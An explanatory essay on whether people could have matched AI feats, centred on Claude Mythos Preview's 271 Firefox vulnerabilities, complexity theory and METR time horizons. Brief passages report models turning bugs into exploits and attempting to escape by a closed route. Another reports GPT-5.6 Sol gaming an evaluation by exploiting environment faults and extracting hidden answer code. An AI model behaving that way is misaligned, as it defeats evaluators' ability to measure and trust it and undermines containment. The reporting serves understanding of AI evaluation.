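# The "sufficiently dedicated analyst" objection: could people have done what an AI system did?

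## What the argument claims and what is concluded from it

When an AI system does something striking, a common reply is that a large, skilled and patient enough group of people could have done the same. Those who make this reply usually conclude that the system has shown less than it seems to have. This is the dedicated-analyst argument, and the phrase "sufficiently dedicated analyst" is a descriptive label rather than a quotation. Sceptics of AI claims use the argument most, but people who welcome a result sometimes rely on its main premise too, as happened with the Firefox web browser in the spring of 2026.

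In April of that year Mozilla, Firefox's developer, released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security vulnerabilities (mistakes in the code that an attacker might be able to exploit). All 271 had been found by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Earlier in the year a previous Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had gone through nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code and produced 112 reports, 22 of which turned out to be security bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Firefox was a hard place to find bugs, and Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models' ability to carry out attacks, told Axios that his team chose it because security researchers had scrutinised it for decades (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

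In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, judged the new model to be as good as the best experts at finding bugs by reasoning through source code. Until then, Mozilla had relied heavily on fuzzing, in which a program feeds masses of malformed input to the software and watches for crashes. It needed those experts, who are few, to find the kinds of bug that fuzzing misses. Holley had found no category of vulnerability that humans can find and the model cannot. His team also had not come across "any bugs that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher."

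He offered this as encouragement, in answer to commentators who predict that future models will find vulnerabilities nobody can understand. Engineers build software like Firefox out of modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct. The result is complex, but not without limit, so Holley expected the defects to be finite in number and understandable to humans. A footnote to the post adds that as AI systems take on more of the programming, codebases may outgrow human comprehension, and the complexity of the bugs may then grow as fast as the ability to find them, or faster. The reassurance therefore depends on how people have built Firefox up to now.

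Within days, journalists were using Holley's sentence in different ways. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) kept close to his meaning and presented it as a sign that there was a finish line. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* used it as the sub-headline, where it makes the number directly above seem less impressive. The Next Web quoted it and replied that the bugs were ordinary, and that the point was that no human team could have found 271 of them so fast. Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, likewise wrote that the difference lay in cost and throughput. In Taiwan, 林's *人工智慧揪出Firefox數百漏洞* (2026) ran under a headline that instead placed the model's ability beyond human limits, although the article itself claims only that top researchers had failed to notice some of the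 bugs.

Apart from that one headline, nothing in this exchange contradicted Mozilla's observation. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a dispute that was already under way over whether Mythos marked a new era of hacking or Anthropic was building hype around a fairly normal step up. Both sides could use Holley's sentence to support their position.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

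1. An AI system produced a certain result.
2. A sufficiently skilled person could have produced each part of that result.
3. Therefore a large, skilled and patient enough group of people could have produced the whole of it.
4. If people could have produced a result, it matters less that an AI system produced it.
5. Therefore this result matters less than it seems to.

Most speakers stop at line 3, leaving premise 4 unstated, and let the listener supply the rest. This is how a sentence that Holley meant as good news could become a deflating sub-headline without a change in its content.

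Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and in the Firefox case the evidence for it is expert judgement after the fact. Mozilla's engineers read finished reports and concluded that a first-rate researcher could have written them. They were well placed to judge, having spent years analysing such researchers' work. But a bug looks easier to find once someone has pointed it out, and Mozilla did not have a group of experts search the same code for comparison. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published in May, describes a sample of the bugs. One was 15 years old and required a careful arrangement of unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser; another had been in a component that transforms documents for 20 years; a third involved a table with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years. An engineer can follow each description, which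 is good evidence that people can understand the bugs but somewhat weaker evidence that people could have found them, since nobody reported them for a long time.

The step from premise 2 to line 3 assumes that if people could have done each part, they could have done the whole. Any one person in a theatre could sit in the front row, but the whole audience could not. Similarly, even if an elite researcher could have found any one of the 271 bugs, the world may not have enough elite researchers with enough free months to find them all. The assumption is fairly safe for bug-hunting given unlimited time, because finding one bug seldom depends on having found another. Mozilla split its search into parallel jobs, each aimed at a single file. Feats that consist of one long chain of steps are harder to divide among people.

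The reply from The Next Web leaves premise 2 unchanged but adds a time limit to line 3. Whether the time limit belongs there depends on which meaning of "could" is intended and what conclusion someone wants to draw.

Premise 4 is false as a general rule. A scribe could have copied any page that came off an early printing press, but it would be odd to infer that the press did not matter. The step from "people could have" to "so it matters less" is sound in some cases, though. Suppose somebody claims that a model has found a class of vulnerability that humans cannot find. Showing that good researchers find such vulnerabilities would refute the claim, and the result would matter less than that person had thought. Whether the step is sound therefore depends on the kind of importance meant, and speakers commonly have one of three kinds in mind.

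### Not superhuman, not important, not dangerous

Some people conclude that the system is not superhuman. To support this, they have to show that people match the system on the measure in question. According to Mozilla, the model equals the best researchers in the kinds of bug it finds but does not surpass them, which supports the conclusion on that measure. Mozilla's testimony does not cover the rate at which bugs are found. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

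That jump is a poor measure of the model alone, however. The April total includes 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found internally beyond the announced 271, about a third of them with older techniques such as fuzzing. More than a hundred people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla's engineers had also built a pipeline around the models, which generated test cases, discarded reports that nobody could reproduce and removed duplicates. The security blog post flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?* objects that if Mozilla can swap one model for another in this pipeline, then the pipeline is the most important variable and the model is getting credit that belongs elsewhere. The objection has some merit, but Mozilla also reports that a better model improved every stage of the work, from finding candidate bugs to explaining them. Whether cheaper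 models could have found the same bugs is a separate dispute. The 2025 figures cannot show how many bugs people would have found if Mozilla had put the same single-minded effort into a search by hand.

Others conclude that the result is not important. Testing that claim requires evidence about how serious the bugs were and what would have happened to them otherwise. Mozilla released severity ratings in May, and 180 of the 271 bugs were rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Holley wrote that a single such bug in a well-defended product would have been a red alert in 2025. Before the ratings came out, Eduard Kovacs wrongly inferred at SecurityWeek that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor, because Mozilla's official advisory credited only three of its more than 40 entries to Claude. His guess was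 reasonable given what Mozilla had released by then, but Mozilla bundles bugs that it finds internally, and three other entries in the advisory covered 316 bugs between them.

Raw totals generally deserve suspicion. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, reported that Anthropic had 23,019 vulnerability findings from Mythos and that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, about 8%. Of 27 severity ratings, 13 were too high. The Firefox total is more reliable because Mozilla's engineers fixed all 271, but Mozilla assigned the severity ratings itself and does not usually build an attack to test them.

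The second point, what would have happened without the model, is harder to settle. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the number extraordinary. A commenter wondered whether a regular code audit would have found about as many. That is a good question to ask when judging the result's importance, and Holley's sentence does not answer it. Even if an elite researcher could have found a bug, perhaps nobody was about to look.

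The argument gives the least support to the conclusion that the result is not dangerous. People have attacked browsers for decades using bugs that people found, so bugs that people can find are the kind that have already done harm. Another of Schneier's readers asked how many of the 271 could be exploited by anyone other than the few state-backed attackers who can already do this. This reader treats an ability that some people already have as nothing new. But if that ability spreads from a handful of governments to many more people, the danger grows even without any new kind of skill.

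Judging the danger requires other evidence, such as whether anyone can turn the bugs into working attacks, who has access to the system, and how quickly users receive the fixes. These questions can be assessed without deciding whether a person could have found the bugs. Reassuringly, Mozilla points out that a highly rated bug is seldom enough to compromise Firefox, since an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through successive layers of defence. Its logs also show repeated attempts by the models to escape by a route that earlier design work had closed. More worryingly, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 turned bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the programs in web pages, into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. The Next Web also reports a test by the UK government's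 AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though it could not reliably attack organisations with strong defences. Schneier thought that the technology favours defenders, on the assumption that they can write the patches and get them to users quickly.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The word "superhuman" in the first of these conclusions is imprecise. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Finding bugs in a browser is only one domain, so the Firefox result could neither establish nor rule out superintelligence in this sense. Bostrom's account is still useful here because he distinguished three ways a system could surpass people.

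EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* uses the definition from Bostrom's book: a speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's example of a detailed computer simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

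EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system is strongest on problems that divide into parts its members can solve in parallel. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* offers the large company as a familiar partial example, though Bostrom had in mind systems much more powerful than any existing group.

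A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises it as able to carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice. The analogy is with the gap between people and other animals, since a million chimpanzees given a million years would not draft a contract.

The dedicated-analyst argument bears mainly on claims of quality superintelligence. It has almost no force against a claim of speed superintelligence, which by definition does what human minds do, but faster. Saying that people could have done the same work in more time only repeats that definition. The argument is similarly weak against a claim of collective superintelligence. If matching a system would take thousands of well-organised experts, anyone who says such a group could match it has conceded that the system performs like a very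 large organisation. Line 3 of the argument does directly contradict a claim of quality superintelligence, which is that the system can do something people cannot. But because of the words "in practice", a group that would need several centuries of work to match the system would not show that people can do the task in Bostrom's sense.

Going by Mozilla's evidence, the Firefox bugs do not support a claim of quality superintelligence. The search was unusual for its pace and breadth, with many copies of a model working on separate files at once. In that respect it resembles, within a single domain, what Bostrom meant by speed and collective superintelligence. Holley's footnote identifies where this could change, which is in a codebase that no person can reason about. A system that found the bugs there would be doing something people cannot do in practice, and the argument would then fail at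 premise 2.

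## Fixing what "could" means

Holley wrote that an elite researcher could have found any of the Firefox bugs, without saying how long the researcher would have had or whether anyone would have paid for the search. He did not need to, because his point was that people can understand the bugs. But anyone who uses his sentence to discount the result has to settle both questions, because "could" has at least three meanings.

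A result is possible in principle if some finite amount of human work would produce it, with no limit on people or time. It is feasible if people who exist could produce it within the time and money that the purpose allows. It is likely if someone would have done the work had the AI system not existed. Any likely result is also feasible, and any feasible result is also possible in principle, but the reverse is not always true. The dedicated-analyst argument fails when someone shows only that a result was possible in principle, then draws a conclusion that requires it to have been feasible or likely.

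### Following a program by hand

People could in principle perform any computation. The reason goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who wanted to define exactly what it is to calculate by rule. "Computer" was then the name of a job, and Turing worked from what a person in that job does: look at a symbol on squared paper, consult a finite set of rules, write or rub out a symbol, and move to another square. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes the computable numbers as those whose decimals are "calculable by finite means". It also describes a universal machine, which can carry out any such calculation when given the instructions. Turing also observed, in a remark reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, if "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine.

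Today's AI systems run on digital computers, so Turing's account covers them. Everything a system did took a finite number of steps, each simple enough for a clerk to carry out. Where the program calls for a random choice, the clerk can roll dice, and if one clerk dies, another can continue from the same papers. People could therefore, in principle, have produced any text, proof or piece of software that an AI system has produced. The exceptions are achievements that depend on speed, such as answering a caller before she hangs up, and those that need something besides computation, such as a chemical experiment.

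The arithmetic for one current model shows how little this guarantees. Anyone can download the weights of Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine how a model responds. Mistral (2026) puts the total at 1.05 trillion, but the model uses only 52 billion of them for each token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one.

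If each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, each token takes 104 billion operations. This rough estimate leaves out some work, such as relating the new token to the text before it. A person who took ten seconds over each operation, never made a mistake and never stopped to eat or sleep would need 1.04 trillion seconds, or about 33,000 years, to produce one token. Ten seconds is fast for multiplying two numbers of several digits on paper. If all 8 billion people alive shared the work perfectly, each would do 13 operations and they would finish the token in 130 seconds. A reply of 300 tokens, which is a few short paragraphs, would take them almost eleven hours.

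No real organisation could come near this. The work can't be shared perfectly, because many operations need the results of earlier ones. Printing all the weights at 500 numbers to the page would take about two billion pages, and somebody would have to get the right pages to the right people. Working out one token of Mistral Large 4 by hand is possible in principle but not feasible.

But the clerks in this example copy the model's own method, and people usually have quicker ones. Someone writing a letter can simply think of the next word. A critic of the dedicated-analyst argument therefore cannot use the 33,000 years as an estimate of the human effort that an equivalent result would take. The clerks also rely on the system whose work they are supposed to match, because they start from weights that Mistral has already trained. To obtain those weights by hand, they would have to run a similar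 calculation, with extra steps to adjust the weights, over an enormous body of text.

### Work that people could have done but would not have

When the investor Reid Hoffman published his book *Superagency*, his team made about 2,000 copies, each with a personalised cover, custom photographs and a blurb written for its reader. According to the software company Valence's summary of an interview with Hoffman's chief of staff, Aria Finger, this would have been too expensive without AI.

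A designer who can also write could make any one of the copies. If each copy took one person a day, all 2,000 would take nine people about a year. Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, could have found and paid nine such people. But hardly anyone would employ nine people for a year to personalise a promotional gift, so without AI the books were feasible but unlikely to be made. For a small publisher with a fixed budget, the same project would be infeasible, because what counts as feasible depends on how much money is available for the purpose.

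Valence's summary describes experiences of this kind as "previously impossible", when they were possible but nobody would have paid for them. The AI enthusiast here makes the opposite mistake to the sceptic, who says that people could have done something when it was merely possible in principle. Finger's own test for an application of AI is whether "we could have done this at all before". Hoffman's team could have made the books before, but at a price it would not have thought worth paying.

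The 15-year-old Firefox bug may be another example of work that people could feasibly have done but probably wouldn't have. To argue that the model's discovery of it is unimportant, a critic has to show that somebody was likely to find the bug anyway. A critic who claims only that the model is not superhuman has to show that people could feasibly have matched it on the same task, even if nobody was going to try.

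### Why the amount of work matters

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues against dismissing the time a task takes as a practical detail. A defender of the argument might dismiss the hours in this way and reply that it only matters whether people can do the task at all. Aaronson allows that the difference between 10 seconds and 20 may well be a matter for engineers. But he is interested in much wider gaps, which he treats as differences of kind, such as the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

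Aaronson's field, computational complexity theory, is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, *n*. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps grows like *n*² or some other fixed power of *n*, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ, doubling each time *n* increases by one. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about *n*² steps, while trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ. The times below are for clerks who need ten seconds a step and share the work perfectly.

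| Size *n* | *n*² steps, one person | 2ⁿ steps, one person | 2ⁿ steps, 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 10 seconds |
| 50 | 7 hours | 357 million years | 16 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 × 10²³ years | 50 trillion years |

A larger team can keep up with polynomial growth over a wide range of problem sizes, but it hardly helps against exponential growth. Suppose the work doubles each time the problem size increases by one. Eight billion is roughly 2³³, so if one person can manage a problem of size *n* in a given time, all of humanity can manage only size *n* + 33. By size 100, no number of people that could ever exist would be enough.

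Aaronson takes one of his examples from a letter the logician Kurt Gödel sent to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel considered how to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. One method, which requires no talent, is to write out every string of symbols up to that length and check whether any of them is a valid proof. Aaronson notes that for *n* = 1,000, even with only two symbols to choose from, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer got through the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings.

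The fact that people could in principle have produced a result is a poor reason to discount it. By that standard, every proof a mathematician has ever found deserves a discount, since a patient clerk with no understanding of mathematics could have reached it by writing out strings of symbols. Nobody discounts Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on those grounds, and the reasoning is no better when an AI system has found the proof. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue from results in computability and complexity theory that discovering proofs is inherently difficult. They conclude that the recent successes of automated theorem provers, programs that solve logical puzzles by search, and language models don't count against this argument.

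A similar point applies to sceptics about machine intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Aaronson imagines a table that lists every conversation up to some generous length, together with a suitable next reply. A program that looked up its answers in this table would pass. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle pass the test. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks no program could ever pass must say something about the resources it would need. Likewise, the claim that people could have matched a program is true but almost uninformative unless it includes numbers for the resources they would need.

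Aaronson's essay does not, however, draw a line between what people can and cannot feasibly do. Producing a token of Mistral Large 4 takes a fixed number of steps, which a data centre completes in a fraction of a second. Complexity theorists usually disregard a constant difference in speed, even when one calculator is billions of times faster than another. Aaronson stresses that the problems they call intractable are ones that all experience suggests are at least as hard for humans as for computers. He also grants that statements about growth need not imply anything about problems of the size that people care about. For example, a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but in practice it would be much faster than a polynomial one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. His examples show that the amount of work can matter to a question of principle. But to find out whether people could feasibly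 have done a particular thing, one has to count the people and hours it would have taken.

### A proof that nobody can read through

People can check the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in principle but not in practice, and philosophers have argued about it for decades. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 124 years when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken succeeded in 1976. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain that Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs (diagrams of points joined by lines) and had a computer check each one, which took more than a month. If the computer ran only 100,000 steps a second, a clerk doing the same steps at ten seconds each would need about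 82,000 years, and a thousand clerks sharing the work would need 82 years.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether anyone knows the four-colour theorem in the way that mathematicians know other theorems. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, set out his argument. On the traditional view, a proof is convincing, can be written in a formal language, and is surveyable, which means roughly that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. The proof of the four-colour theorem meets the first two conditions, but no single person could check all of it in a lifetime. Mathematicians have to trust a machine for the rest, and they do so because of their experience with machines rather than by reasoning. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first piece of mathematics people knew partly by experiment.

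Tymoczko's puzzle arises only if "surveyable" means that people could feasibly survey the proof. The proof is finite, so a long enough relay of clerks could go through it, and it would be an ordinary surveyable proof if possibility in principle were enough. Secco and Pereira complain, with some justice, that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in the whole argument and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. The distinction matters because a mathematician who has checked none of the 1,834 graphs can still understand why checking them all would settle the question.

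Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If I cannot follow a good mathematician's complicated proof, I do not conclude that it is a proof in some new sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat the computer's proof differently. He seems right about what a proof is, but his reply does not explain how anyone comes to know the theorem. Tyler Burge later offered an explanation, which Duede and Davey defend. A mathematician in the middle of a long argument relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step. She is entitled to trust that memory without first running experiments on it, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. Burge held that Appel and Haken were entitled to trust their computer in the same way. It went through the graphs as they would have, only faster and without tiring, and they understood the procedure well enough to say at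 any moment what the machine was doing.

In Burge's reply, it matters that people could have done the same work, even if only in principle. He asks what kind of knowledge the computer gives, and the answer depends on whether people understand the steps, not on how many hours the work would take them.

Duede and Davey deny that the defence applies to neural networks, which include language models. Researchers understand how to train a network well, but generally nobody can say what rules the trained network follows to get from a question to an answer. Duede and Davey compare it to Burge's example of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. The genius's record may give people good grounds for belief, but in their view it does not give people mathematical knowledge. A clerk who worked through the weights of Mistral Large 4 by hand would be in the same position, having carried out every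 step himself with no idea why the answer was right. A person could therefore follow an AI system's steps without being able to reason their way to its result.

Duede and Davey think people can get round this difficulty if a second program checks the network's proof by rules that people do understand. People can then know the theorem on the checker's authority, however long the proof is and however obscure its origin. Such proofs may become common. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) predicts that AI systems will soon produce proofs too large and complex for anyone to verify in a lifetime. But even a perfectly reliable checker would not provide everything mathematicians want from a proof. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, points out that a proof can certify that a conclusion follows without making clear why it holds, and that mathematicians also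 read proofs for the methods and connections in them. A claim that people could have matched an AI system's proof is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether those people would have had to understand the proof.

### How large is "sufficiently"?

The word "sufficiently" also causes a problem when a speaker lets the imagined team grow after every success. If a model finds one bug, a good researcher could have found it. If it finds 271, a large team could have found them. If it finds ten thousand, a larger team could have, given more years. "Sufficiently" then means "as much as it would have taken", which makes the claim true by definition. No result could count against it, so it cannot help anyone tell an ordinary result from an extraordinary one.

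People made claims like this about the four-colour problem long before a computer solved it. Appel and Haken recall that it attracted, among others, high school students who blamed all unsolved problems on "the incompetence of the older generation". According to a well-known story, the mathematician Hermann Minkowski told his students at Göttingen that only third-rate mathematicians had tried the problem, set about proving the theorem himself, and admitted defeat some weeks later. He could discover that he was wrong because he had named a particular mathematician, himself, and made the attempt. It is harder to test the claim that some sufficiently gifted mathematician could prove the theorem without a computer. Duede and Davey report that nobody has yet produced a proof that a person can check unaided. The claim may still be true, and decades without such a proof do not refute it, because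 its supporters can always answer that the right mathematician has not come along.

Aaronson noticed something similar among people who deny that a machine could think. They list things they say no program will ever do, and when asked what would follow if a program did them all, they tend to ignore the question or extend the list. He values complexity theory partly because it can force people to commit to a claim that might turn out to be false. People who make the dedicated-analyst argument should have to commit to such a claim too.

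Enlarging the imagined team can be an honest revision by someone who has learned that the task was bigger than it looked, and going from one researcher to 500 is a large concession. The mistake is to keep enlarging the team without reconsidering the conclusion. People who want an AI system to look impressive can make the opposite mistake, shrinking the team until they are comparing the system with one person who has only an afternoon to work.

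Both sides can avoid this by settling four things before they look at the result: who the people are, how many of them there are, how long they have, and which tools they may use. Who they are matters because an average professional and one of the few dozen best in the world may differ enormously. The time limit should cover both person-hours and calendar time, because finding a vulnerability after attackers have used it is of limited value. Tools are harder to settle. Aaronson remarks that a person with pencil and paper could laboriously run algorithms that seem beyond the unaided mind, and asks why pencil and paper should be allowed if a computer is not. There is no natural cutoff, but in practice it makes sense to allow whatever such people normally work with, apart from AI systems of the kind under discussion. A security researcher could use a fuzzer, for example, but not Mythos Preview.

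For Firefox, a claim that specifies all of this might be that twenty researchers as good as the best Mozilla has worked with would find at least 200 of the 271 bugs within a year, using the source code, fuzzers and debuggers but no language model. Nobody has run that test, but people who know the field could still estimate the odds. If the twenty researchers found only 60 of the bugs, the claim would be false, and adding another twenty would not make it true.

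## Estimating the people and hours a feat would need

The figures in the Firefox example, twenty researchers and one year, were invented. Anyone using such a claim against a real result needs a way to estimate both numbers and some idea of how wrong the estimates could be.

### Comparing systems with people who have limited time

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) places artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a continuous scale based on human working time, whereas people often treat it as a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. The paper defines a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

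A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in a picture or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exam papers and short articles, a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers and negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a new operating system. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

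The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo doesn't count how long the AI system runs or how many copies of it are running, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it.

Ngo adds a second quantity, the number of people, to describe systems that outdo more than a single expert. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. When he thinks of superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo everyone alive working together for a year. If each person worked 220 eight-hour days, that would be about 14 trillion person-hours. Nobody could run the comparison, but the definition is still more specific than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" because it gives an amount of work.

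With smaller values of *t* and *n*, the argument that people could have done this becomes the claim that *n* people with time *t* would have done at least as well as the AI system. Someone can test that claim or estimate its probability. The two quantities have to stay separate because some tasks can't start until others are finished, so 500 people may not be able to do 500 days of one person's work in a single day.

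Ngo's definitions cover most cognitive tasks, while the argument usually concerns a single feat. A system could do better than a year of human work at one task and worse than ten minutes of human work at another, so an estimate for one feat is weak evidence of where the system belongs on Ngo's scale.

### What the people know at the start

A commenter under Ngo's post objected that he had not specified what the people know at the start. The physicist Edward Witten can answer many questions about string theory in a second, and a chess grandmaster can find a strong move just as fast, but both draw on years of earlier thought. The commenter had once spent a month or two puzzling over a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and could then immediately list the consequences of a design change. The commenter suggested excluding such preparation from the comparison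 by having the people start out knowing only what appears several times on the internet.

Ngo replied that working out the lidar's design is a one-month task and that his framework counts it as one. He thought it unfair to test a system on the very questions that one expert has spent a month studying, since the system probably knows things about lidar in general that the expert does not. This is a reasonable defence of a definition that covers most cognitive tasks. It is a weaker defence of a claim about a single feat, because the estimate can depend entirely on whether the imagined team has already done the month of study. Another reader pointed out that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes more than a year. An estimate of two days' work by an expert surgeon leaves out those years of training, and whoever makes it should state this.

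The first commenter also doubted that tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for machines. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new lidar might each take a person a month. The commenter expected language models to be able to summarise the book soon, but never to design the lidar without new algorithms. Ngo accepted that machines would not become capable of all one-month tasks at once, but expected these capabilities to arrive closer together than people would otherwise think.

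### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar idea to measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

METR first finds out how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original set included 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds and others on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longer tasks, writing code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any twice. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and the recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes.

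METR then runs a model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person and *p(t)* is the model's chance of completing it. The fit determines *h* and *b*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

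On the same curve, the chance of success is 80% when (t/h)ᵇ equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). For a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, the 80% horizon is 80 minutes if *b* is 1 and 20 minutes if *b* is one half. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs a reliable system. Neither horizon is the time the model itself spends, which might be a few minutes on a five-hour task.

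| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

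The values in the first four rows are from METR's (2026) January release, before it corrected a modelling error and lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figures are from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last row is from METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

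### How far to trust the horizons

METR's human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which are the ones needed to measure the strongest models. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had measured how long people take on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore based largely on judgements of how long people would need, rather than on measurements.

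There are also too few hard tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By February, METR (2026) considered the set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of a later version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models had not changed, and METR attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to chance.

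Some models also cheat. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting faults in the test environment and using forbidden methods more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored such attempts. An estimate of equivalent human work has to leave those runs out, because a person who copied the answer would not be counted as having done the task.

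A more basic objection is that human time is an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of human time, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a serious problem for using the horizons to chart AI progress, but a smaller one for estimating what people could have done, which requires the human time and not the difficulty for a machine.

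For that purpose, the greater worry is that the tasks are artificial. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. METR itself lists several differences from ordinary work: a computer can score every answer, no other agents are involved, and few of the tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource.

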